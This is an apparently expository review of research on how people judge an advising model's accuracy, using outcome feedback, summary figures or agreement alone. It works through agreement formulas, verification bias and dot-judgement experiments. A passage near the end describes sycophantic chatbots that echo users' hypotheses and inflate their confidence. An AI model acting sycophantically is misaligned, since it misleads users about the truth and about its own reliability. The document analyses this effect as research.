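# How people learn a model's accuracy from outcome feedback or from agreement alone

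## What people have to learn about a model, and how it is measured

People who take advice from a computer model have to judge how often it is right. The model may be a program that flags suspicious scans, a score that ranks loan applicants, or a chatbot. Sometimes people can learn its accuracy from outcome feedback, which is information they get after a decision about what was actually true. For example, a doctor can compare the program's reading of a scan with the biopsy result. Often people get no such feedback, but they can still notice how often the model's advice matches their own opinion. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study what people conclude about a model from each signal, and how much they then follow its advice.

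Much of this research uses small, artificial tasks, such as reading a profile of someone who went on a speed date and predicting whether that person wants to see the date again. Lu and Yin (2021) used this task in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*. Each profile listed 22 facts, including the age, gender and race of both people, how many points out of 100 the speed-dater assigned to attractiveness in an ideal partner, and how attractive the speed-dater found this date. The profiles came from real events held for an earlier study, so the experimenters knew the true answer in every case. Participants entered a prediction, saw a model's prediction and whether it matched theirs, and then entered a final prediction, which could differ from their first. At the end, Lu and Yin drew one case at random and paid a dollar if the final prediction for it was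 correct, which gave participants a reason to follow the model whenever they thought it was more likely to be right.

The task is suitable because it takes no special training, most people have views about dating, and they can feel quite sure of a prediction that is wrong.

### The judge-adviser procedure

In what psychologists call the judge-adviser procedure (or judge-advisor system), a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. The "judge" is responsible for the decision, and the "adviser" only supplies a recommendation. Psychologists used the procedure to study human advice long before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) traces it to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. In the 2025 study, participants estimated the distance between two European capitals, saw another person's estimate,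 and could then revise their own. Studies with an AI system as the adviser surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and the format is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them recorded a person's own answer before showing the advice.

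Without a person's first answer, given before they see the model's, a researcher who sees the two agree cannot tell whether the person followed the advice or would have said the same thing anyway. Some experiments show the advice from the start, as many real products do, so the researcher has to estimate the missing first answers from a comparison group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this method. Suppose that 40 of 100 people who never saw the model's answer to a case give a different answer, but only 30 of 100 people who saw it do. This suggests that 10 of the 40 people who would have disagreed accepted the model's answer, so the estimated acceptance rate is a quarter. The method can estimate the rate for a group, but it can't identify which individuals changed their minds.

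Experiments about learning usually have two phases. People first gain experience with the model, and then the researcher measures how far they follow it. Lu and Yin used 20 speed dates for the first phase and 10 for the second, with a questionnaire in between. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted from census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year, with 20 practice cases followed by 40 more.

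The split lets an experimenter vary the model's behavior between groups in the opening phase, then give everyone identical cases with identical advice. If the groups still differ in how often they follow the model, the difference must come from what they experienced earlier. But participants use the model only briefly. Working through 20 cases takes an afternoon at most, while a loan officer may use the same score for years. Raees and Papangelis criticize most studies for measuring reliance decision by decision and neglecting how it develops over time.

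### Feedback, and why it is often missing

Experimenters vary what participants find out after they answer. With case-by-case feedback, participants learn the correct answer after every decision. In the practice phase run by Zhang and colleagues, participants saw each person's actual income category next to the model's prediction, so they could count how often the model was right and notice which kinds of people it got wrong. They could track their own successes and errors in the same way.

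Summary feedback is one overall accuracy figure for a set of past decisions, and it doesn't show which ones were right. Lu and Yin displayed such a figure between the two phases of one of their experiments. A person who reads that the model got 80% of 20 cases right knows that it made four mistakes, but not where. Lu and Yin point out that the person can't work out their own score precisely either, because that would also take the true answers. Summaries also differ in the cases they cover. Lu and Yin's figure described the 20 dates that participants had just judged. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022), which used the speed-dating task with 50 cases, told people in the instructions that the program had been right in 76% of its predictions on an evaluation data set. To use that figure, a person had to assume that the new cases resembled those in the earlier test. *Understanding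 the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) distinguishes the accuracy that a developer states from the accuracy that a user observes.

Without feedback, people can judge a model only from their own answers, the model's answers and whatever else the screen shows, such as a confidence score or an explanation. Some experiments combine types of feedback. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, gave feedback on each case in both phases, and at the end of practice also showed participants their own accuracy and the model's over the last ten cases.

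Many real decisions resemble the condition without feedback. Lu and Yin mention that designers may not tell users how well a model performs, and that privacy concerns can limit users to an aggregate figure. Other obstacles would remain even if developers were as open as possible.

Outcome feedback can be delayed. In Lu and Yin's examples of college admission, long-term investment and matchmaking, years can pass before anyone knows whether a prediction was good. By then the user may have taken the model's advice on thousands more cases, and the developer may have replaced the model.

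In other settings the decision itself hides the outcome. A college never observes how a rejected applicant would have done there, and a bank never observes whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan. People therefore get feedback only on the cases they accept. An admissions officer can eventually count the students the model recommended who then failed, but not the applicants it advised against who were rejected and would have done well. If the officer and the model both undervalue the same sort of applicant, none of those applicants gets in, and the error never appears in the records.

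Sometimes there is no agreed correct answer to give as feedback. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes objective quantities, such as the number of coins in a jar, from judgements that need not have a single correct answer, such as ratings of a service provider. It cites one account on which consensus ultimately settles whether such a judgement is correct. Much professional work falls between these two kinds. There may be a correct reading of a scan or an essay, but if two experts disagree about it, the feedback is an opinion. Where consensus is the only standard, agreement with other people is evidence of being right, and it is harder to say what a user does wrong by checking a model against their own view.

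### Perceived accuracy, trust and reliance

Researchers measure what people have learned about a model in several ways, and the results may not agree. One measure is perceived accuracy, the person's own estimate of how often the model is right. Lu and Yin asked participants for this estimate after the opening phase. Its advantage is that it can be compared with the model's actual accuracy. Someone who guesses 85% for a model that got 70% right has overrated it by 15 points.

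Trust is people's stated confidence in the model, usually given on a rating scale. Lu and Yin asked people to rate their overall trust from 1 (none at all) to 7 (full). They also asked how much people agreed with statements about the model's competence and reliability, and about whether they would have faith in it when unsure. There is no correct trust rating for a model that is, say, 70% accurate. Trust ratings can therefore show that one group trusts a model more than another group does, but not that either group trusts it too much.

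Reliance is how far people's final answers follow the model, and researchers measure it from behaviour. It depends on people's view of their own accuracy as well as the model's. Suppose two people both believe the model is right 70% of the time, but one thinks she predicts 60% of speed dates correctly on her own and the other thinks he predicts 80%. When the model contradicts them, it makes sense for her to switch to its answer and for him to keep his own. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate beliefs about accuracy from reliance. In their account, a person can go wrong by holding false beliefs about how likely the AI is to be correct, or by holding sound beliefs and failing to act on them, and the two faults need different remedies. Better information about accuracy might correct false beliefs, but it would do little for someone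 who isn't motivated to think the case through.

Circumstances can also make trust and reliance differ. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Conversely, they warn that someone may highly trust a system because it aligns with them, without having assessed its advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on them anyway, more for social ease than because they believed the answers. Interviews capture what people say they do, so the study illustrates how the gap can arise but does not measure its size.

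The literature uses the word "trust" for more than one thing. Zhang and colleagues measure how often people adopt the model's prediction and call the result trust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* likewise treats how far people move toward advice as a behavioural measure of trust. Both measure reliance in the sense given above, so a claim that something "increased trust" may be about questionnaire answers or about behaviour.

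### Counting agreement

Three quantities with similar names matter for yes-or-no tasks. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the person's first answer, before any advice has had an effect. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the model's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the model's answer.

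Suppose a participant judges ten speed dates. Her first answer matches the model's in six and differs in four. In one of those four she switches. The agreement rate is 6/10. Her final answers match the model's in seven cases, so the agreement fraction is 7/10, and the switch fraction is 1/4. Now put two other participants next to her:

| | First answers that match | Initial disagreements | Switches | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction |
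|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant A | 6 | 4 | 1 | 7/10 | 1/4 |
| Participant B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7/10 | 5/8 |
| Participant C | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7/10 | 0 |

All three have the same agreement fraction. Participant B gave way to the model in most of their disputes, while participant C might as well have had the screen switched off. The reason is visible in the arithmetic. As long as nobody abandons an answer that the model has just confirmed,

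$$\text{agreement fraction} = \text{agreement rate} + (1 - \text{agreement rate}) \times \text{switch fraction}.$$

The condition is mild. In a pre-study with ten students for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), no one changed an answer that the advice matched. The sample is small, but changing such an answer would be odd, and the software that Zhang and colleagues used prevented it by recording a matching first answer as final.

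Researchers want to test whether people treat a high agreement rate as a sign of accuracy, but a high agreement rate also raises the agreement fraction even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose an experimenter gave one group a like-minded model and another group a contrary one, then compared agreement fractions on those same cases. The experimenter would find "more reliance" on the like-minded model even if every participant had ignored it. Lu and Yin avoid this problem by using a later phase in which all groups see the same cases and the same advice, and they warn in a footnote against confusing the agreement fraction with the earlier level of agreement. For similar reasons, Zhang and colleagues call switching the stricter measure, and Guo and colleagues define reliance only for cases where the person and the AI differ.

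The switch fraction is undefined for someone who never disagreed with the model, and it is unstable for someone who disagreed twice, since it can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. Definitions also vary. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides by the number of initial disagreements, as above. Raees and Papangelis define it as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice, which taken literally would give participant A 1/10 instead of 1/4. Zhang and colleagues had to divide by all cases when the model's prediction was hidden and people could only delegate blindly. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which Bailey and colleagues define as the distance a person moves divided by the distance from their first guess to the advice. Someone who first guesses 900 km, sees advice of 1,300 km and settles on 1,000 km has moved 100 of 400 km, a weight of 0.25.

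None of these measures shows whether following the model was a good idea. In a yes-or-no task, either the person or the model is right whenever they disagree, so researchers who know the correct answers can count how often people switched when the model was right and how often they kept their own answer when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this judges people by hindsight. Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a model that is nearly always right was unlucky, and may have relied on it the right amount. They instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and doesn't know the outcome either.

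The experiments have to establish how closely perceived accuracy and reliance follow a model's real accuracy when people get case-by-case feedback, a summary, or no feedback. When people don't see outcomes, the experiments also have to establish how much they use the agreement rate to judge accuracy instead. If it strongly influences their judgment, they should overrate a model that makes the same mistakes they do and underrate a complementary model, which tends to be right where they are wrong.

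## What outcomes and agreement can tell an ideal learner

To judge how well people learn a model's accuracy, researchers need some idea of how much people could learn. One benchmark is an ideal learner who remembers every case and revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If she would need hundreds of cases to tell two models apart, participants shouldn't be faulted for failing to do so after 20. And if a signal misleads even her, people can't avoid being misled by paying closer attention to it.

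In a task with two possible answers, each case falls into one of four groups: the person and the model are both right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. With case-by-case feedback, the learner can count how many cases fall into each group. Summary feedback gives her the total number that the model got right. The agreement rate combines the cases both got right with the cases both got wrong, and without outcomes she has no direct way to separate them.

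### Learning from outcomes

A learner usually starts with some expectation. Suppose she expects a model to be right 80% of the time, and this expectation is worth 10 cases, meaning that she holds it as firmly as if she had already watched the model succeed 8 times and fail twice. Under the standard rule for this problem, the Beta-Bernoulli rule, she adds the real successes and failures to the imaginary ones:

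$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{\text{imaginary successes} + \text{real successes}}{\text{imaginary cases} + \text{real cases}}.$$

If the model then gets 5 cases right and 5 wrong, her estimate becomes (8 + 5)/(10 + 10) = 0.65. If her expectation had been worth 100 cases, the same ten outcomes would have lowered her estimate only to 0.77. The rule is named after the Beta distribution, which describes how likely she thinks each possible accuracy is, and Bernoulli trials, which are events that either succeed or fail. When her estimate is 0.65, her distribution still has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so she can't yet rule out a model that is right half the time or one that is right 80% of the time.

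The rule assumes that the model's accuracy stays the same and that future cases resemble past ones. If the developer replaces the model, her old counts come from a model she is no longer using.

It takes many outcomes to tell apart models of similar accuracy. A learner might know that a model is right either 70% or 80% of the time and think the two equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of 80% by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. Each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, so one failure cancels about three successes. If she picks the likelier accuracy after 20 cases, the number Lu and Yin gave their participants for practice, she will be wrong about 30% of the time. After 150 cases, she will still be wrong about 8% of the time.

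The usual sample-size calculation in statistics gives a similar number. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an 80% model differs from a 70% one, at the conventional 5% significance level, she needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} + 0.84\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.8 - 0.7}\right)^2 \approx 150.$$

An ideal learner would learn as much about a model's overall accuracy from one summary figure covering 150 past cases as from going through all 150. To compare the model's accuracy on several types of case with the same precision, the learner would need the outcomes of about 150 cases of each type.

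### Learning from agreement

Now take the outcomes away. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy, $m$ the model's accuracy, and $s$ the shared error rate, the share of all cases that both get wrong. The person is wrong in $1-h$ of the cases and the model in $1-m$. Adding these counts the shared errors twice, so at least one of them is wrong in $(1-h) + (1-m) - s$ of the cases. In the rest, both are right:

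$$\text{both right} = 1 - [(1-h) + (1-m) - s] = h + m - 1 + s.$$

With only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same answer. The agreement rate is therefore the share both get right plus the share both get wrong:

$$\text{agreement rate} = h + m - 1 + 2s.$$

The learner can observe the left side. On the right there are three unknowns, and even if she knows her own accuracy, two remain.

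The simplest way to get rid of one is to assume that errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to fail on the cases the person gets wrong than on the cases she gets right. Then $s = (1-h)(1-m)$, and the formula becomes

$$\text{agreement rate} = hm + (1-h)(1-m) = (1-h) + (2h-1)\,m.$$

Agreement now rises with the model's accuracy in a straight line, with a slope of $2h-1$. For someone who is right 70% of the time, the slope is 0.4, so she agrees with a model that is right 70% of the time in 58% of cases and with one that is right 80% of the time in 62%. By the same sample-size calculation as before, she would need about 1,200 cases to tell these two agreement rates apart, eight times as many as with outcomes. For someone who is right half the time, the slope is zero, so she agrees with every model in 50% of cases and learns nothing about its accuracy from agreement.

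Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, use this formula to show that a judge who treats the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy underestimates every adviser who does better than chance, unless she is always right herself. If she is right 70% of the time, a perfect adviser agrees with her only 70% of the time, so she can never learn in this way that an adviser is better than she is. She can still rank advisers correctly if their errors are independent of hers, because better advisers then agree with her more often.

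That ranking fails when errors are not independent. Suppose the person and the model are each right in 70% of cases. Their shared error rate $s$ can then be anywhere from 0, if they never fail on the same case, to 0.30, if they always do. The pair's accuracy could be at most $1-s$, which they would reach by choosing the right answer whenever either of them has it. The table also shows the model accuracy that a learner would infer if she knew she was right 70% of the time and assumed independent errors.

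| Shared error rate | Agreement rate | Accuracy inferred by assuming independence | Best accuracy the pair could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| 0.09 (independent) | 58% | 70% | 91% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 0.30 | 100% | impossible (175%) | 70% |

All four models are equally accurate. From agreement alone, she judges the model that never shares her errors to be less accurate than a coin flip, even though it could help her the most. The model that makes all her mistakes appears flawless to her, but it can't correct any of them.

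The last column gives the best accuracy the pair could reach, and they may fall well short of it. To reach 100% with the first model, the person would have to pick the right side every time the two disagree, which happens in 60% of cases. If she settled disagreements by tossing a coin, she would be right 70% of the time with any of the four models. A complementary model helps only if the person has some way of telling whether she or the model is right.

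A careful learner can still use agreement to set limits on a model's accuracy without assuming independence. The model's accuracy equals her own, plus the share of cases where only the model is right, minus the share where only she is right. So if they agree in 95% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. At 100% agreement, the model is exactly as accurate as she is, which is a reason to trust it as much as herself and no more. At 70% agreement, if she is right 70% of the time, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

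She can also work out a minimum for how often she and the model make the same error. They can't both be right more often than she is right, so any agreement beyond her own accuracy must come from shared errors. If she is right 70% of the time and agrees with the model in 90% of cases, they share errors in at least 20%.

A summary figure makes agreement much more useful. If she knows her own accuracy $h$, as well as $m$ and the agreement rate, she can solve the formula for $s$ and fill in all four kinds of case. A low agreement rate with a model she knows is as accurate as she is would then be good news, because it means they fail on different cases.

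### More than two answers

With more answer options, two wrong answers may differ. Write $c$ for the chance that the person and the model give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Then

$$\text{agreement rate} = h + m - 1 + s(1 + c),$$

and with two options $c = 1$, which gives back the earlier formula. If there are $k$ options, errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, then $c = 1/(k-1)$ and agreement rises with the model's accuracy at the rate $(kh-1)/(k-1)$. For a person who is right 70% of the time, the rate goes up from 0.4 with two options to 0.6 with four. Someone who is right half the time learns nothing from agreement in a yes-or-no task, but on four-option questions she is well above chance and the rate is 0.33. Agreement is better evidence here because two people who are guessing seldom hit on the same wrong answer.

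This advantage depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If one wrong option attracts nearly everyone, as a trick question is designed to do, $c$ approaches 1 and the task is like the yes-or-no task again. The extra options also create an ambiguity. With $h = m = 0.7$, an agreement rate of 70% could mean that the person and the model are both wrong in 15% of cases and always choose the same wrong answer, so the pair could reach 85%. It could also mean that they are both wrong on the same 30% of cases and always choose different wrong answers. The pair then can't do better than 70%, because every disagreement is between two wrong answers.

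### Weighting agreement by confidence

People are surer of some answers than of others, and an ideal learner would use this. Suppose she is right 90% of the time on one set of yes-or-no cases and 55% of the time on another, and can tell which set a case belongs to. If her errors and the model's are independent, agreement rises with the model's accuracy at a rate of 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 on the first set and 0.1 on the second. The difference in evidence is larger than this eightfold difference in rates, because the precision of her estimate depends on the square of the rate. If the model is right 75% of the time, she learns about as much from one case in the first set as from 76 in the second.

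Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people without feedback use this. Suppose a judge is 80% confident in her answer and the adviser disagrees. If she only counted agreement, she would score the adviser as wrong, but if she uses her confidence, she gives the adviser 20% of the credit, because there's a 20% chance that she made the mistake. In their account, this also lets her discover that an adviser is better than she is, because a good adviser agrees with her most consistently on the answers she is sure of. For example, if she is right on 90% of the cases she is sure of and 55% of the others, with half of her cases of each kind, she is right 72.5% of the time overall. A perfect adviser then agrees with her on 72.5% of all cases and on 90% of the cases she is sure of.

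The 20% is exact only if she has no idea how good the adviser is. If she already believes the adviser is right 80% of the time, then a disagreement leaves her with two equally reliable opinions, and Bayes' rule gives each a 50% chance of being right. The more accurate an ideal learner already believed the adviser to be, the less she would lower her estimate of its accuracy after a disagreement.

She can also use her confidence to detect a model that shares her errors. On cases where she is right 55% of the time, even a perfect model would agree with her only 55% of the time, so a model that agrees with her on nearly all of them must be sharing her mistakes. On cases where she is right 90% of the time, high agreement is much weaker evidence of shared errors, since a perfect model would agree with her on all of 20 such cases about 12% of the time. Her uncertain cases are therefore better for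 detecting shared errors, though they are nearly useless for measuring accuracy.

All of this requires that her confidence match her accuracy. Suppose she feels 90% sure on a group of cases but is right on only 60% of them. A perfect model would agree with her 60% of the time, and she would infer that its accuracy was (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8, or 62.5%. A model that repeated all her mistakes would always agree with her. She expects a perfect model to agree 90% of the time, so at first she would think this one was perfect, although it is right on only 60% of the cases. Weighting by confidence makes this worse, since it gives the most weight to the cases where she is most mistaken. Pescetelli and Yeung acknowledge that people who learn from agreement will overestimate advisers who share their mistakes. They expect this to be common, because people who base their judgments on the same incomplete information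 tend to make the same errors.

### Using one's own beliefs as the yardstick

The calculations so far keep the learner's own answer fixed while she judges the adviser, but a disagreement should also make her doubt herself. Formal epistemologists, philosophers who study rational belief with probability theory, have built models that revise her trust in the adviser and her belief in her own answer together. In a simple version, the adviser is either always right or answers at random, and the learner gives each possibility a 50% chance. She also thinks a certain claim is 80% likely to be true. If the adviser affirms the claim, Bayes' rule raises her trust in the adviser from 50% to 62% and her belief in the claim from 80% to 92%. If the adviser denies it, her trust falls to 29% and her belief to 57%.

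This is a better rule than counting agreement, since she learns something from being contradicted. But how she rates the source still depends on what she believed beforehand. If she believed a false claim, an honest source that denied it would still lose her trust. Consistency doesn't help her either, because a source that affirms the same claim ten times leaves the same record whether the claim is true and the source reliable, or the claim is false and the source always reports the opposite of the truth. She needs outside information to tell these apart, such as how often claims of that kind are true.

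Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, study what happens over the long run when a learner's own reasoning is slightly biased. In their model, a person faces a long series of questions, such as how well masks stop disease or how much fraud there was in an election, and never observes the true answers. On each question she has her own noisy reasoning and a report from a source, such as a news outlet. They define the accuracy of either one as its correlation with the truth, and its bias as its correlation with the position that one political side would favor, after removing any connection between that position and the truth. Crucially, they assume she is certain that her own reasoning has no bias, even if it does.

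If she is right about that, she learns over many questions exactly how accurate each source is and can then rely on the good ones, even if her own reasoning is almost worthless on any single question. The random errors in her reasoning average out, much as they do for a person who is right only 55% of the time but has an enormous number of independent cases.

A small bias changes this. Write $a$ and $b$ for the accuracy and bias of her reasoning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for those of the source. The correlation she observes between her own conclusions and the source's reports is $a\alpha + b\beta$. Since she believes that $b$ is zero, and in the basic version of the model knows $a$, she divides by $a$ and arrives at

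$$\text{trust in the source} = \alpha + \frac{b}{a}\,\beta.$$

A learner with a bias of 0.05 is choosing between a neutral source with accuracy 0.8 and no bias, and a partisan source on her side with accuracy 0.4 and bias 0.9. If her own reasoning has accuracy 0.5, she estimates the partisan source's accuracy at 0.49 and correctly prefers the neutral one. With the same bias but a reasoning accuracy of 0.1, she estimates it at 0.85 and prefers the partisan source. When her reasoning is weak, she expects even an excellent source to match it only loosely, so a slightly closer match looks like strong evidence of accuracy.

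Gentzkow and colleagues also find that a learner who is unsure how good her own reasoning is may become overconfident in it. Hearing from sources on all sides may not help, and can make disagreement worse, because she judges every source by the same biased reasoning. These results hold even if she admits that she might be biased, as long as she considers only small biases possible. They may not hold for someone who seriously considers a large bias possible, but Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological research to argue that few people do. The theory also assumes that the truth never comes out. Even occasional outcomes would give her a way to check her reasoning.

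In that model the source's reports don't depend on what the learner thinks. A chatbot's reports may, because of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with what its user has said, whether or not it is true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyzes a user who forms a hypothesis from some initial data, tells it to a chatbot, and receives further examples. An unbiased chatbot would draw the examples from the real process the user is trying to understand, and a user who updated by Bayes' rule would get closer to the truth. The paper's sycophantic chatbot draws examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, but the user assumes they come from the real process and counts each as fresh evidence.

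They prove that, averaged over many such users, the probability of holding any given hypothesis is the same after the conversation as before it. If 30 users in 100 started with the right idea, about 30 will have it at the end. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own hypothesis and becomes steadily more confident in it. This happens even without wishful thinking. The users' only mistake is their assumption about where the examples come from. A user who knew the true source would ignore the examples, because the chatbot would have produced the same ones whether or not the hypothesis was right.

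The agreement formula illustrates how sycophancy distorts a count of agreements. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so that they agree in 62% of cases. If the model instead repeats the person's answer in a random half of cases, its accuracy falls to 75%, but the agreement rate rises to 81%. A user who learned from agreement would think the model had improved.

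### When the decision hides the outcome

A doctor may find out whether a patient was ill only if she does a biopsy, just as a college never sees how its rejected applicants would have done. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) studies what a decision maker in this position can learn about a machine that advises her.

In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, a doctor sees a long series of patients. For each one she forms her own opinion, sees the machine's recommendation, and does a biopsy if the chance of disease seems high enough. The machine is either better than she is, in which case she should follow it whenever they disagree, or worse, in which case she should overrule it. She knows the error rates of both types but not which one she has. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, but only on patients who had a biopsy, a flaw they call verification bias.

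Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. Suppose the better machine detects 90% of ill patients and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy ones, while the worse machine detects 60% and raises a false alarm for 30%. The doctor is between the two, detecting 75% of ill patients and wrongly suspecting 20% of healthy ones. She does a biopsy when a patient's risk is at least the average for the clinic. Suppose she has the better machine and always follows it, in a clinic where 10% of patients are ill. Out of 1,000 patients, the machine recommends a biopsy for 90 who are ill and 90 who are healthy. Each confirmed illness multiplies her odds that the machine is the better one by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), but each false alarm cuts those odds to a third (0.1/0.3), so she becomes convinced that it is the worse one. She ignores the best evidence in its favor, the 810 healthy patients it correctly left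 alone, because nobody checked them.

If 70% of patients are ill, the doctor makes the opposite error. The worse machine now produces 420 confirmed illnesses and only 90 false alarms, so the doctor comes to think it is the better one. The 280 ill patients it missed never have a biopsy.

A doctor who makes her own decisions and only watches the machine learns the truth, because the patients she selects show her how both its positive and its negative recommendations turn out. De Véricourt and Gurkan's main result concerns a doctor between these extremes, who follows the machine when she believes in it and her own judgment when she doesn't. If the machine is better and the disease is rare enough, her belief never settles. While she doubts the machine, she makes her own decisions, gets a fair test of it and comes to trust it. Then she starts to follow it, sees mostly its false alarms and loses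 trust again. With the numbers above, this happens when at most 23% of patients are ill. When more are ill, she learns that the machine is better. If the machine is worse, she learns this when at most about 58% of patients are ill. Above that, her belief eventually settles, but it may be wrong.

De Véricourt argues that mistrust need not be the only reason this doctor overrules a better machine year after year (*Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the researchers' business school). But mistrust does add to the problem. De Véricourt and Gurkan also show that a doctor who gives the machine's errors too much weight can, if she does so strongly enough, reject a better machine permanently.

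The failure depends on her ignoring the unchecked patients. She would learn the truth if she could observe every patient's outcome. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that she would also learn it without any extra outcomes if, for each patient who didn't have a biopsy, she updated on the combination of her own opinion and the machine's. In the clinic where 10% of patients are ill, she would agree with the better machine that no biopsy is needed in about 65% of cases, and with the worse machine in about 51%. Each such agreement should therefore raise her odds that the machine is the better one by about a quarter.

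But this proof assumes that she knows her own error rates and that, among patients with the same condition, her errors and the machine's are independent. If both tended to miss the same kind of tumor, she would treat each shared miss as evidence that the machine is accurate.

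## Experiments with simulated human advisers

Psychologists used advisers presented as people to study how people learn from agreement before researchers studied it with machine learning models. Participants go through the judge-adviser procedure many times, and only some of them get feedback after each case. The adviser has a face or an avatar, but a computer program chooses its recommendations, so the experimenter can give it any combination of accuracy and agreement rate, including some that would be hard to find in a real person.

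In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies, and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed opinions of advisers quickly, and lowered those opinions more readily than they raised them. An ideal learner judging a fairly accurate adviser also gives a failure more weight than a success, so this asymmetry isn't necessarily a mistake. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) cite Yaniv and Kleinberger's work as evidence that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback.

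Pescetelli and Yeung think people learn an adviser's accuracy from agreement alone by weighting agreement by their own confidence. They call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and tested it in three experiments published in 2021.

### Advisers who judge independently

In all three experiments, two boxes of dots appeared side by side for 160 milliseconds, and participants judged which box had more. The software kept adjusting the difference so that everyone got about 70% right. On average, one box had about 210 dots and the other about 190.

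Participants marked their answer on a scale that ran from certainty about the left box to certainty about the right box. They then saw a photograph of an adviser, heard a recorded voice give the adviser's opinion, and marked the scale again. Participants with case-by-case feedback heard a tone if their final answer was wrong. The others went straight to the next trial. In the first experiment, both groups also saw their overall score at the end of each block of trials, so even participants without case-by-case feedback had a fair idea of their own accuracy.

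Pescetelli and Yeung measured reliance as the change in people's confidence after an adviser agreed with them minus the change after the adviser disagreed. They call this difference influence. To measure trust, they asked participants every two blocks to rate each adviser from 1 to 50 on four qualities, including accuracy, trustworthiness and influence. They combined these ratings into one score and subtracted the ratings participants had given before receiving any advice, in case some advisers' faces looked more competent than others.

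The first experiment had 46 participants, half of whom received feedback. Each participant met each of four advisers 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. One adviser in each pair was calibrated, meaning that she was always right when she said "I'm sure" and made all her errors when she said "I think". The other was no more accurate when she said "I'm sure".

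The advisers' errors were independent of the participants', so agreement carried some information about accuracy. Someone who is right 70% of the time agrees with the 80% advisers in 62% of cases and with the 60% advisers in 54%. After 100 encounters with one adviser of each kind, a person who only counted agreements would rank the two correctly almost nine times in ten. Agreement also carried some information about calibration. A calibrated adviser who says "I'm sure" agrees with this person 70% of the time, compared with 62% for the uncalibrated 80% adviser.

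Participants gave higher ratings to accurate advisers and to calibrated ones, and were also influenced more by them. Pescetelli and Yeung found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. But groups of 23 people are too small to rule out a moderate difference, so this doesn't show that agreement worked as well as outcomes. In the group without feedback, the effects of accuracy (p = 0.07) and calibration (p = 0.05) on ratings fell just short of significance, but both qualities had significant effects on influence in each group.

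### Separating agreement from accuracy

With independent errors, a more accurate adviser also agrees more often, so the first experiment couldn't show which of the two participants were responding to. The second, with 46 new participants, separated them. The program waited for the participant's answer and then made the adviser agree or disagree at a rate that depended on whether that answer was right. For a participant who gets 7 out of 10 trials right, this gave four kinds of adviser:

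| Adviser | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Shared error rate | Adviser is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, 80% agreement | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 15% | 75% |
| 80% accurate, 60% agreement | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 5% | 63% |
| 60% accurate, 80% agreement | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 60% accurate, 60% agreement | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 15% | 38% |

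The third adviser makes most of the participant's own mistakes, while the second, a complementary adviser, is usually right when the participant is wrong.

Without feedback, participants rated the agreeing advisers as more competent and didn't reliably distinguish accurate from inaccurate advisers. Agreement accounted for about 18% of the variation in their ratings (generalized eta squared). With feedback, accuracy accounted for 20% and agreement for 6%. So participants who heard a tone after every wrong final answer still rated agreeing advisers somewhat higher, even when the advisers were equally accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people value agreement for its own sake. It may also matter that the tone depended on the participant's final answer, so participants had to work out whether the adviser had been right.

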